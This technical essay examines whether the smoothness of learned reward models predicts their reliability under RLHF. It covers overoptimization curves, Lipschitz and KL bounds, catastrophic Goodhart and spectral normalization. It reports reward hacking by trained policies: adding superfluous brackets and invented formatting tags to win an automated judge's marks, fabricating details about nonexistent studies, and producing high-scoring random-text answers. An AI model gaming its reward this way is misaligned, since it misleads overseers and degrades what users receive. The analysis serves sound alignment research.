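# Is the smoothness of a learned reward function a meaningful measure of its trustworthiness?

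## What is a smooth reward function, and what would make one trustworthy?

A reward function assigns a number to a piece of behaviour, such as a robot's movement, an image or a written answer. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, making behaviour with higher numbers more likely. A programmer can write a reward function that counts points in a video game, but for many tasks, such as judging whether a summary is faithful, nobody can write one. Developers therefore fit the function to human judgments, usually people's choices between two alternatives. The result is a neural network, called a learned reward function or reward model, that is used in place of a human judge and scores far more behaviour than any person could review.

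The stand-in is imperfect, so a system trained to score highly can end up behaving badly in ways that score well. Researchers call this reward hacking. They would like to know in advance which reward models will stay reliable under this training, and one proposed sign is smoothness. A function is smooth if small changes to its input, or to the weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network), change its output only a little. Smoothness is appealing partly because researchers can try to compute it without asking anyone to judge quality. Whether the result is relevant to trustworthiness depends on which kind of smoothness it measures and what "trustworthy" means, and both terms are vaguer in ordinary use than they seem.

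### From comparisons to a score

The standard recipe for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see a prompt x and two responses, and pick the better one. To turn the picks into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives as follows. Give each response a hidden strength p > 0, and let the chance that a beats b be p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Write each strength as the exponential of a score r, and the chance becomes

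P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points means 95%. The network that produces r is usually a language model with one small extra layer, the "head", which converts the model's internal representation of the finished response into a single number. Training adjusts the weights to minimize

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

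averaged over all the pairs. If the network scores the chosen response one point higher, the pair costs 0.31; if it scores it one point lower, 1.31. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing.

There are two common ways to use the finished score. Best-of-n draws n responses from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. It leaves the language model's weights alone. Reinforcement learning does change them: it trains the language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy, to produce high-scoring responses in the first place. Most developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting policy, and maximize

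average r(x, y) − λ · KL(trained policy ‖ starting policy).

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio, in nats, of the trained policy's probability to the starting policy's, taken over responses that the trained policy produces. It is zero when the policies agree. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular way of restraining RLHF as of 2026. The policy that maximizes the objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/λ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Errors in the score therefore have an exponential effect. With λ = 0.1, a response that the reward model overrates by half a point gets about 148 times the weight it should.

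### Overoptimization and the gold model

A learned reward function always overrates some responses, and optimizing a policy harder against it turns up more of them. At first, both the policy's score (the proxy reward) and its actual quality (the true reward) improve. Later, the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization. Measuring overoptimization with people is expensive because each level of optimization tested needs many new human judgments.

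Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round the expense by replacing the people. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and declared its score to be the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained much smaller proxies on the rest, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy and read off the gold score along the way, with the starting policy's average set to zero. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and starting policies, they found that two simple curves fit the gold score R:

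- best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the true reward rises at the start, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen only for illustration, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats. Best-of-n moves log n − (n − 1)/n nats from the starting policy, so the true reward would peak at about n = 150 and the whole gain would be gone at about n = 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at the origin, so it cannot be right very close to the starting policy.

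They also interpreted the coefficients. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for high proxy scores then partly selects for noise, and if the noise and the true reward vary equally, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward on average. They tie this loss to the gap between α and the steeper slope of the proxy's own curve. Because this kind of noise never makes the true reward fall, they explain the decline differently. They attribute most of β to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data, where its score no longer tracks quality. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Larger proxies had smaller values of β.

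The pattern can occur without neural networks. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a toy example with a handful of possible outputs, where the proxy gives too high a score to some poor outputs that are rare at first. As the KL penalty weakens, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40.

Researchers still regularly use the gold-model design. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number M of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The height of the peak grew in line with √(log M), which is very slow, since squaring the number of comparisons raises √(log M) by only 41%. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) averaged two gold models and found that 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy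 reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. The gold reward levelled off and did not collapse, but quality still suffered in ways an average can hide. Policies trained against one of the proxies invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions.

The design measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model but not, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the gap between the gold model and what people want. Most of this literature uses "true reward" to mean the score of a bigger network, which can differ widely from what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), the gold model trained to judge short stories agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

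### A working definition of trustworthiness

The curves suggest a testable definition. A reward model is trustworthy over some range of optimization if the true reward does not fall as a policy optimizes the proxy.

Trustworthiness depends on the range of KL divergence considered. The proxy in the illustration above is trustworthy up to 4 nats and untrustworthy beyond. It also depends on the optimizer, since reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and a peak at 4 nats under one method is little guide to where the peak falls under the other. The penalty matters too. Wang and colleagues attribute the levelling-off in their experiments to the KL penalty, and in an exploratory run with a looser penalty the gold reward fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak. Their reward models therefore satisfy the "does not fall" clause partly because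 of the penalty. A fair comparison of two reward models has to hold the optimizer, the penalty and the starting policy fixed. The clause is also lenient, because a model can satisfy it even when half of the apparent gain isn't real.

Accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons that a reward model gets right, is easy to compute, and nearly everyone reports it. But it is measured on a fixed set of responses, and optimization moves the policy away from that set, so accuracy alone does not make a reward model trustworthy. Raychev and colleagues compared two kinds of language-model judge that write a verdict. Judges that reasoned before the verdict were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size. When the same judges were used to train policies, those that answered directly produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings, as rated by the gold model. The experiment shows that optimizing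 against a more accurate judge can produce a worse policy. It does not show that reasoning caused the difference, because the two kinds of judge had also been trained differently.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, go further and write that the only known reliable way to quantify a reward model's robustness is to run the optimization and see how long reward hacking takes to appear. This is slow and expensive, and people checking the results can miss small failures. A measure computed from the reward model beforehand would be very useful, and smoothness is a candidate.

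### Three things called smoothness

Three pieces of mathematics recur. The Lipschitz constant of a function r is the smallest L for which

|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ L · (distance between a and b)

holds for every pair of inputs. It is a worst case over all pairs. The function sin(10x) never leaves the range from −1 to 1, yet its Lipschitz constant is 10, because that is its slope at x = 0.

The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.5) triples the length of the vector (1, 0) and halves the length of (0, 1), so its spectral norm is 3. If one layer of a network stretches distances by at most 3, the next by at most 2, and the step between them doesn't increase distances, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 6. Developers can therefore limit this constant by limiting the spectral norm of each layer's weight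 matrix.

Sharpness concerns weights. For a loss at weights w it is the largest increase that a small shift can cause:

sharpness = max over shifts ε no longer than ρ of [loss(w + ε) − loss(w)].

At w = 0, with shifts of up to 0.1, the loss w² has a sharpness of 0.01 and the loss 100w² has a sharpness of 1.

Papers on reward models apply these tools to different objects. Input smoothness concerns how much a fixed reward model's score changes when the text, image or motion it scores changes slightly. The Lipschitz constant measures this, but it depends on how distance between inputs is defined, and a good distance is hard to choose for text.

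Weight sharpness concerns how the score of a fixed response changes as the reward model's weights change. Many training algorithms compare each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, then make responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) ask how much the reward model's weights would have to change to move a response to the other side of the average. If only the final layer changes, the amount is the gap between the response's score and the group average, divided by the distance between the response's internal representation and the group's average representation. A gap of 0.2 gives a ratio of 0.05 at a distance of 4, and 0.2 at a distance of 1. Their method gives less influence to responses with a low ratio, but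 it doesn't produce an overall score for the reward model.

Measuring the policy's weight sharpness leaves the reward model unchanged. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) treats the average proxy reward as a function of the policy's weights, and estimates its sharpness by shifting those weights in 32 random ways and recording the largest drop in reward. The result depends on both the policy and the reward model at one point in training, so the same reward model can appear flat with one policy and sharp with another.

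These quantities can differ greatly. A simple reward model multiplies a vector of features h by a vector of weights w and adds up the results. If w = (0.1, 0) and h = (100, 0), the score is 10. Moving the features by a distance of 1 changes the score by at most 0.1, but moving the weights by the same distance can change it by 100. The model is smooth with respect to its input features but very sensitive to changes in its weights. A claim that a reward model "is smooth" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what is being changed and, if it is weights, which model's.

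### Why smoothness looks like safety

The intuition that smoothness makes a reward function more trustworthy comes from adversarial examples. Researchers have known since the 2010s that an imperceptible change to an image can change how a neural network classifies it. Reward hacking looks similar, because a small change that is irrelevant to a response's quality can greatly raise its score from a reward model. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often corresponds to sharp peaks in the proxy reward. In one of their experiments, a language model that was supposed to solve school mathematics problems learned to add superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags, which raised its marks from an automated judge.

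A short argument supports the intuition. Suppose the true reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Two responses are 0.1 apart, and the proxy's scores for them differ by 2 points. Their true rewards differ by at most 0.1, so the proxy has misjudged the difference by at least 1.9. If a proxy changes faster than the true reward can, it must be wrong somewhere, and we can detect this without examining the responses.

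The argument assumes that the true reward is smooth. But adding "not" to a medical instruction is a tiny edit with a large effect on quality, and a reward model should react to it. Ackermann and colleagues concede that in mathematical reasoning, one could argue that only a single correct answer deserves any reward, which would make the true reward a spike. They also concede that the argument works in only one direction, because a proxy may have broad, flat peaks that are wrong, and a method that favours flatness could steer the policy onto them.

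The comparison with adversarial examples is also loose. Bukharin and colleagues tried two established attacks that make small edits to a text, one by swapping in synonyms and the other by altering the style. They counted a strict success when the edited response scored above the starting policy's average while its gold score was nearly two standard deviations below. Neither attack succeeded on any of their test prompts. When they instead used reinforcement learning to train a policy to write bad, high-scoring responses from scratch, it succeeded on every prompt. Attacks of this kind on leading reward models found responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. The small-edit attacks were built for older and weaker networks, so their failure is only modest evidence that reward models are locally well behaved. The trained policy's success is stronger evidence that the damaging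 errors lie far from ordinary responses, which fits Gao and colleagues' reading of β. A bound on how the reward behaves over short distances is less informative about errors that far away.

Smoothness may even make a reward function less trustworthy. Lambert remarks in passing that reinforcement learning is more likely to exploit a reward function when it forms a smooth surface. He cites no experiment, but the idea is reasonable, since a smooth reward function is easy to optimize whether or not higher reward means better behavior.

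### Training aid or measurement

Some work uses smoothness as a training aid. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trains reward models that give a running score after every token (a word or fragment of one), with a penalty on the squared difference between neighbouring scores. The reasoning is that most tokens are filler and should not change the score much. Some tokens are informative, though, so the strength of the penalty needs tuning. The reported benefit is less noise in the running score.

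*TDRM* (2025) measures smoothness by taking neighbouring steps in a chain of reasoning, dividing the change in score by a distance between the steps, and averaging over a dataset. A lower figure means a smoother model. The paper presents the formula as inspired by the Lipschitz constant, but an average can be far below the worst case, which is what the Lipschitz constant measures. If 999 pairs have a ratio of 0.1 and one pair has a ratio of 50, the average is about 0.15, while the Lipschitz constant is at least 50. Strong optimization may well lead a policy to that one pair.

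The two uses also need different evidence. A training aid works if reward models trained with it lead to better policies, even if the reason, such as reduced noise, has little to do with steep slopes. A measurement has to work on finished reward models. Given two of them and the same optimizer, true reward should hold up longer for the one with the better smoothness figure. An experiment that adds a smoothness penalty and gets a better policy supports the training aid, but it supports the measurement only if the figure also correctly ranks reward models trained without the penalty.

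## What does a smoothness bound guarantee when the reward is optimized?

A smoothness figure would be most valuable if developers could draw conclusions from it before training any policy. Some conclusions follow mathematically if we assume, for now, that we know the exact Lipschitz constants of the reward model and the true reward, and agree on how to measure the distance between two responses.

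### How fast the error can grow

Let e(y) be the proxy reward of a response y minus its true reward. A constant e is harmless, but optimization causes harm when it moves the policy towards responses with a larger e than those in the training data. We therefore need to control the average of e over the trained policy's responses minus its average over the training data.

If the proxy changes by at most L_proxy per unit of distance and the true reward by at most L_true, then e changes by at most L_proxy + L_true. (The worst case is a stretch where one rises while the other falls.) Now pair off the policy's responses with training responses. Between the two members of a pair, e can rise by at most (L_proxy + L_true) times the distance between them. Averaging over the pairs gives a bound, and the best bound comes from the pairing with the smallest average distance. That smallest average is the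 Wasserstein distance W between the two distributions. If half of the policy's responses coincide with their partners and the other half lie at a distance of 1, for instance, W is at most 0.5. So

(average e under the policy) − (average e on the training data) ≤ (L_proxy + L_true) · W.

With L_proxy = 2, L_true = 1 and W = 0.5, the proxy's average overrating can grow by at most 1.5 points.

The bound follows from Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (2025), a paper on aligning language models with little human data, uses for similar bounds. W equals the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, taken over all functions with a Lipschitz constant of 1. For any two distributions, then, some error function reaches the bound or comes as close to it as you like. Tightening the bound requires knowing something about e besides its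 Lipschitz constant.

In most applications L_true is a guess, but in online advertising it can be bounded. Mou, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search*, trained a planner network to spread an advertiser's spending over a day, and an evaluator network, in effect a reward model, to predict how much value a plan would bring per unit of budget. They prove that the true value has a Lipschitz constant of at most √T · R_m, where T is the number of times the system adjusts its bids and R_m is the highest ratio of value to price among the advertising slots. They bound the gap between predicted and actual performance by the evaluator's average error on its training data, plus a Wasserstein distance multiplied by the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the true value and the evaluator. They report a constant of 1.62 for the true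 value and, from 8,000 sampled pairs of plans, 2.2 for the evaluator, so each unit of Wasserstein distance adds 3.82 to the bound.

Making the evaluator smoother lowers the formula's Wasserstein term but raises the training error. Mou and colleagues point out that an evaluator with too small a constant cannot fit its data. Suppose two past plans lie a distance of 1 apart and their true values differ by 1.5. An evaluator with a constant of 0.5 can score them at most 0.5 apart, so it must misjudge at least one of them by 0.5 or more.

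In a live test on the shopping site Taobao, a Lipschitz constraint on the planner raised sales by 1.8%. The constraint kept plans from changing too much when the target was better than any result in the data. This result is evidence for limiting W, but it doesn't show that a smoother evaluator is more reliable.

When an agent acts over many steps, the errors add up. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) applies the same duality to an agent that plans inside a learned simulation. Each step contributes the error in the predicted reward, plus L times the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual next state, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the agent's expected total future reward. Over ten steps with a reward error of 0.1, L = 2 and a distance of 0.05, the total error can reach 2 points. *Dual-Frontier* calls the Lipschitz assumption "indispensable" because without it, a small error in the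 predicted state could cause a large error in the expected reward, as when a simulation misplaces a robot by one centimetre and shows it on a path when it has actually gone over a cliff.

### What the bound implies for the true reward

A developer mostly wants to know whether the true reward will rise. The gain in true reward equals the gain in proxy reward minus the growth in the average error. With the numbers above, if the training data came from the starting policy, a proxy with a constant of 2 can gain at most 1 point over a distance of 0.5, while the error may grow by as much as 1.5. Even if the policy gains the full point, the guarantee is only that the true reward has fallen by no more than 0.5. That already follows from the true reward's constant of 1, which limits any change over that distance to 0.5, whatever the policy optimizes.

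This holds whatever the numbers are. The proxy gain is at most L_proxy · W, so subtracting (L_proxy + L_true) · W leaves at most −L_true · W. Taken alone, the Wasserstein bound therefore never guarantees more about the true reward than the true reward's own smoothness does. The bound of Mou and colleagues has the same limitation, because it too uses only averages over the data.

Smoothness becomes informative when the proxy is also accurate on individual responses. Suppose the proxy errs by at most 0.2, in either direction, on every training response. Then its error on a new response is at most 0.2 plus 3 times the distance to the nearest training response. If the policy's responses are on average 0.1 from the nearest training response, their average error is at most 0.5. The average error at the start was at least −0.2, so it has grown by at most 0.7, and a proxy gain of 1 point guarantees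 a true gain of at least 0.3. The argument works because a policy can move far in Wasserstein distance while staying close to the training responses, just by producing the best of them more often.

This version depends mostly on accurate labels; smoothness only extends their accuracy to nearby responses. But preference datasets usually contain one choice per pair of responses, which is a noisy hint about their difference in quality, not an accurate score for either. The guarantee also weakens quickly with distance. At a distance of 1 from the nearest training response, the error could be 3.2 points. Bukharin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find bad answers that score highly, some with random text in the middle. These answers are probably at least that far from anything in a training set.

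### The ceiling on the score, and why tails matter

Developers who run RLHF usually track KL divergence and not Wasserstein distance. KL divergence limits the gain in score only if very high scores are rare enough among the starting policy's responses. Call the scores sub-Gaussian with spread v if

average of exp(k · (r − mean of r)) ≤ exp(k²v²/2) for every number k,

which roughly means that extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation v. Under this condition, Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, shows that for any trained policy

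gain in average score ≤ v · √(2 · KL).

The proof is short. A standard inequality (due to Donsker and Varadhan) gives, for every k > 0, that k times the gain is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average above. The sub-Gaussian condition replaces that logarithm by k²v²/2, and dividing by k leaves

gain ≤ KL/k + kv²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at k = √(2 · KL)/v, where it equals v · √(2 · KL). A later remark in Mroueh's paper omits the factor of 2, but the bound fails without it. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation v, shifting their mean by m produces a KL divergence of m²/(2v²) nats, so the gain m is exactly v · √(2 · KL).

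A Lipschitz score inherits light tails from a well-behaved starting policy. Picture responses as points scattered normally, with standard deviation s in each direction. A standard result in probability is that any score with Lipschitz constant L is then sub-Gaussian with a spread of at most L · s, however many dimensions there are. The ceiling becomes

gain ≤ L · s · √(2 · KL).

With L = 2 and s = 0.5, the score can rise by at most 2 points at 2 nats from the starting policy and 4 points at 8 nats. Actual gains can come close to the bound. Best-of-n with n = 150 moves the policy about 4 nats, where the bound is 2.8 standard deviations for normally distributed scores. The best of 150 such scores averages about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean.

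The same reasoning applies to the error e, with L_proxy + L_true in place of L. In the example, the average error can grow by at most 1.5 · √(2 · KL), which is 1.5 points when the KL is half a nat. So if both rewards are smooth, a policy that stays very close to its starting point can't gain a large reward purely from error.

Smoothness is only one way to get this ceiling. Clipping the score to between −M and M also gives the ceiling, with v = M, however jagged the score is. A developer can also sample responses from the starting policy and examine the spread of their scores, without estimating a Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz bound would cover the rarest responses, which sampling misses. But the bound doesn't help if distances between responses are heavy-tailed, because even a linear score then has extreme values.

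The ceiling also limits both good and bad gains. Mroueh presents it as a limit on how much alignment training can improve a model, and notes that somewhat heavier tails would raise it by adding a term proportional to the KL divergence. A higher ceiling could allow more real improvement, but also more reward hacking.

Mroueh extends the analysis to the true reward. If the proxy increasingly overrates responses as policies move away from the starting policy, the upper bound on the gain in true reward is the square-root term minus a term proportional to a KL divergence. This resembles the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues, d(α − βd), although the KL divergence in the subtracted term is that of the policy that would be optimal for the true reward. The theorem assumes that the overrating grows, and the proxy's steepness neither causes this growth nor rules it out.

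*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can reach any average proxy reward at a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. The policy constructed in the proof slightly raises the probability of extremely high scores. For example, if the chance of a score above x is 1/x³ for x of 1 or more, the standard deviation is below 1, so an ordinary sample would include few extreme scores. If a policy raises the chance of a score above one million from 1 in 10¹⁸ to 1 in 10,000, the average score rises by about 150 points, and the KL divergence is about 0.003 nats. With sub-Gaussian scores of the same spread, 0.003 nats would allow a gain of less than 0.1.

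If those huge scores are errors, nearly all of the policy's responses are no better or worse than before, and the true reward is no higher than at the start. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. But they also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

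Independence is essential to that result. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1, and the proxy's error is normal with standard deviation 2 for responses of middling quality (a true reward between −1 and 1) and zero for all others. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet very high proxy scores come almost entirely from middling responses with lucky errors, so the true reward levels off however high the score goes. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1.)

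Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. On responses written by a chat model, the 7-billion-parameter model's scores looked approximately normal. On random strings of tokens, its results were ambiguous. They also searched for the strings that this model scores highest. The best one they found scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and the tests measured the tails of the score, not of the error. Still, they suggest that ordinary reward models already have the light tails that a Lipschitz bound would guarantee. Since the reward models of Gao and colleagues were overoptimized anyway, Kwa and colleagues suspect that the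 features that raise the error also lower the quality, which a Lipschitz bound doesn't prevent.

### From a flat policy to an accurate reward

The results so far concern how smoothly the reward model's score changes with its input. Ackermann and colleagues instead consider how the average proxy reward changes with the policy's weights. They argue that if this average is flat around the policy's final weights, the policy rarely produces two similar responses with very different scores. They also argue that such pairs are a sign of an inaccurate proxy.

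The first link comes from robotics, where *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) considers a controller that draws each action, such as a set of forces on a robot's joints, from a normal distribution with a fixed spread. The controller's weights determine the mean. A small change ε in the weights moves the mean action by about Jε, where the Jacobian matrix J records how the mean responds to each weight. Moving the mean by some amount has the same effect as adding that amount to every action. So if the average reward stays the same for all weight changes up to a size E, it also stays the same under any disturbance to the actions that those weight changes could have produced.

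Lee and Yoon state that the policy is robust to disturbances within a radius of at most ‖J‖ · E, plus a small correction, where ‖J‖ is the spectral norm of J. This is an upper limit on the radius, but a safety guarantee would need a lower limit. Suppose J stretches one direction by 10 and another by 0.1, and E = 0.1. The formula gives a radius of up to 1, but the weight changes cover disturbances of only up to 0.01 in the second direction, so flatness doesn't establish robustness to larger ones there. Ackermann and colleagues add the assumption that the weights can move the mean action in every direction. This rules out a radius of zero, but the radius can still be tiny.

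Experiments by Lee and Yoon support the connection between flatness and robustness. They trained simulated robots with and without a method that seeks flat regions of the reward. Adding random noise to a running robot's actions reduced its average reward from 4,758 to 1,469 after standard training, and from 6,523 to 4,949 after training with the method. This shows that flatness can make a policy more robust, but it doesn't test whether a learned reward is accurate, because the reward came from the simulator.

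Ackermann and colleagues extend this to a reward that is not perfectly flat. Say that the average proxy reward drops by at most h when the actions shift by up to D. Assume also that the proxy's gradient changes by at most B per unit of distance. Then the proxy's gradient at the mean action is at most

G = h/D + B·D/2 + B · (average size of the policy's random noise).

Two actions form a sharp pair if they are within δ of each other and their proxy rewards differ by more than K. At least one action in any sharp pair must lie farther than (K/δ − G)/B from the mean action. The probability P of drawing a sharp pair is therefore at most twice the probability that the noise moves a single action that far from the mean.

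The bound depends heavily on how flat the maximum is. Suppose the action is one-dimensional, the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and B = 5, D = 0.1, K = 2 and δ = 0.5. If h = 0.05, then G is about 1.15 and the region has a radius of 0.57, nearly six standard deviations, so sharp pairs almost never occur. If h = 0.3, then G is about 3.65, the radius shrinks to 0.07, and the bound on P is 0.97, which is nearly useless. The bound also weakens as the number of dimensions grows. If the action has 1,000 dimensions, each with the same noise, the average size of the noise is about 3.2 and the last term of G alone is about 16. That is more than K/δ = 4, so the proposition gives no bound, however flat the maximum is.

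The second proposition connects sharp pairs to error. If the true reward has Lipschitz constant L, the true rewards of two actions within δ differ by at most Lδ. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people therefore prefer either one with a probability of at most σ(Lδ). The proxy's scores differ by more than K, so it predicts a preference stronger than σ(K). When K is greater than Lδ, the predicted and true probabilities differ by at least σ(K) − σ(Lδ). A standard inequality converts a gap of g between two probabilities into an excess loss of at least 2g², and averaging over all the pairs that the policy might produce gives

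excess Bradley–Terry loss ≥ 2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P.

The excess loss is measured relative to a model that knows the true reward. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 0.1, the two probabilities are 0.881 and 0.622, and the excess loss is at least 0.013, which is small compared with the 0.693 that a model would incur by guessing. The formula understates the excess loss from large jumps. For a jump of 10 points, it gives at most 0.29 per sharp pair, while a direct calculation gives at least 3.1.

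The two propositions together require the following:

- The true reward is Lipschitz. Otherwise a jump in the proxy could be correct.
- Actions are continuous, and there is a meaningful distance between them.
- The policy adds normally distributed noise of fixed spread to a mean action, and its weights can move that mean in every direction.
- The proxy's gradient changes at a limited rate. This is itself a smoothness assumption about the reward model, so the argument does not derive the reward model's smoothness from the policy's flatness alone.

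A language model meets few of these conditions. It chooses from a list of discrete tokens with no intermediate values, and defining the distance between two texts is itself a problem. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, suggest measuring distance in the language model's internal representation, and rely on experiments for language models.

Even under better assumptions, flatness would not guarantee a low loss. Sharp pairs set a lower bound on the loss, and flatness lowers that bound by making such pairs rare, but the loss can stay high for other reasons. A low Bradley–Terry loss would not guarantee that the true reward will hold up under further training either, because the loss measures only how well the proxy predicts choices between the policy's current responses.

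### A test that can only detect failure

The test for errors described earlier, which checks for places where the proxy changes faster than the true reward can, remains sound, and developers could apply it in the advertising example. If the true value's slope cannot exceed 1.62, an evaluator with a slope of 2.2 between two plans overstates their difference by at least 0.58 per unit of distance. Mou and colleagues treat 2.2 as close enough to 1.62 to satisfy their constraint, which is reasonable for a training aid, but the excess still proves that the evaluator is wrong somewhere. This proof requires a trustworthy value of L_true, which most applications lack.

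The absence of jumps doesn't show that a reward model is trustworthy. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a Lipschitz constant of zero, and its average reward is flat in the policy's weights. It never produces a sharp pair, so the floor on its loss is also zero. Yet if people compare pairs of responses whose true rewards differ by 3 points, its excess Bradley–Terry loss is about 0.5. It even meets the lenient definition of trustworthiness given earlier, because optimizing it leaves the policy unchanged, so the true reward doesn't fall.

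Reversing a reward model's sign doesn't change its Lipschitz constant, because every difference between two scores keeps its size. But if the original model was accurate, optimizing the reversed one makes the responses worse.

Nor does an error have to be this crude to escape detection. Suppose responses differ only in their amount of detail, x, which is normally distributed under the starting policy with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy reward is simply x. The true reward also equals x up to x = 1, but beyond that point extra detail is padding, and the true reward falls as fast as it rose. Both functions have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty shifts the average of x upward and leaves its spread alone, with these results:

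| KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.17 |
| 4.5 | 3 | −1.02 |

Overoptimization occurs here even though the proxy is a straight line. The proxy's scores have light tails, and its gain equals the √KL upper bound throughout. It has no jumps to penalize under the second proposition of Ackermann and colleagues. As the policy's mean moves, the average proxy reward rises at the same rate before and after the true reward peaks, so the policy's weight sharpness would not reveal the problem either.

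A human comparison would reveal the proxy's error. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would pick a response with x = 1 over one with x = 3 in 88% of comparisons, while the proxy predicts the reverse. No calculation on the proxy alone could reveal this, because the same straight line would be a perfect reward model if more detail were always better.

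## How is a reward model made smooth, and how well can its smoothness be measured?

The Lipschitz constant of a straight line is its slope, but computing the exact constant of a large neural network is intractable. Developers instead limit the constant during training, or compute an upper or lower bound on it. Two of the main methods come from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminator resembles a reward model, because the generator trains to get high scores from it. But developers keep retraining the discriminator on the generator's latest images, whereas a reward model usually stays fixed during RLHF. Success in GANs is therefore weak evidence that a method will work when a policy optimizes a fixed score for a long time.

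### Spectral normalization

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, divide each layer's weight matrix W by its spectral norm. Computing the norm exactly at every training step would be slow, so they estimate it by power iteration. The algorithm keeps a vector u for each layer, random at first, and does the following at every step:

1. Multiply u by the transpose of W and rescale the result to length 1. Call this v.
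2. Multiply v by W. The length of the result, σ, is the estimated norm.
3. Rescale that result to length 1 and store it as the new u.
4. Use W/σ in place of W.

Each multiplication turns the vector towards the direction that W stretches most. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral norm of 3. If the starting vector points equally along both axes, σ is 2.96 after one round and 2.99997 after two. One round per training step usually gives a good estimate, because the weights change little between steps and each step starts from the previous step's u.

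The product of the layers' norms bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, so normalizing every layer gives a bound of 1. The product also bounds the constant of an unnormalized network, but it can be far larger than the constant itself. For example, twelve layers of norm 3 give a bound of 3¹² = 531,441. If these layers alternate between the matrix above and one with rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 3), each pair multiplies both coordinates by 1.5, so the constant is 1.5⁶, or about 11.4. If all twelve layers use the first matrix, the constant is 531,441. The bound is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on whether successive layers stretch the same direction.

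This looseness also makes normalization stricter than it needs to be. For example, a reward of −|x|, where x is the departure from an ideal length, falls by one point per unit on either side of the ideal. A two-layer network can compute |x| by adding the positive part of x to the positive part of −x. Its layers have weights (1, −1) and (1, 1), each with a spectral norm of √2, so the product is 2 although the slope never exceeds 1. Spectral normalization reduces the slope to 0.5. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in bounds, that this is a general limitation of plain networks that use the positive part (ReLU) between layers. More elaborate designs avoid it.

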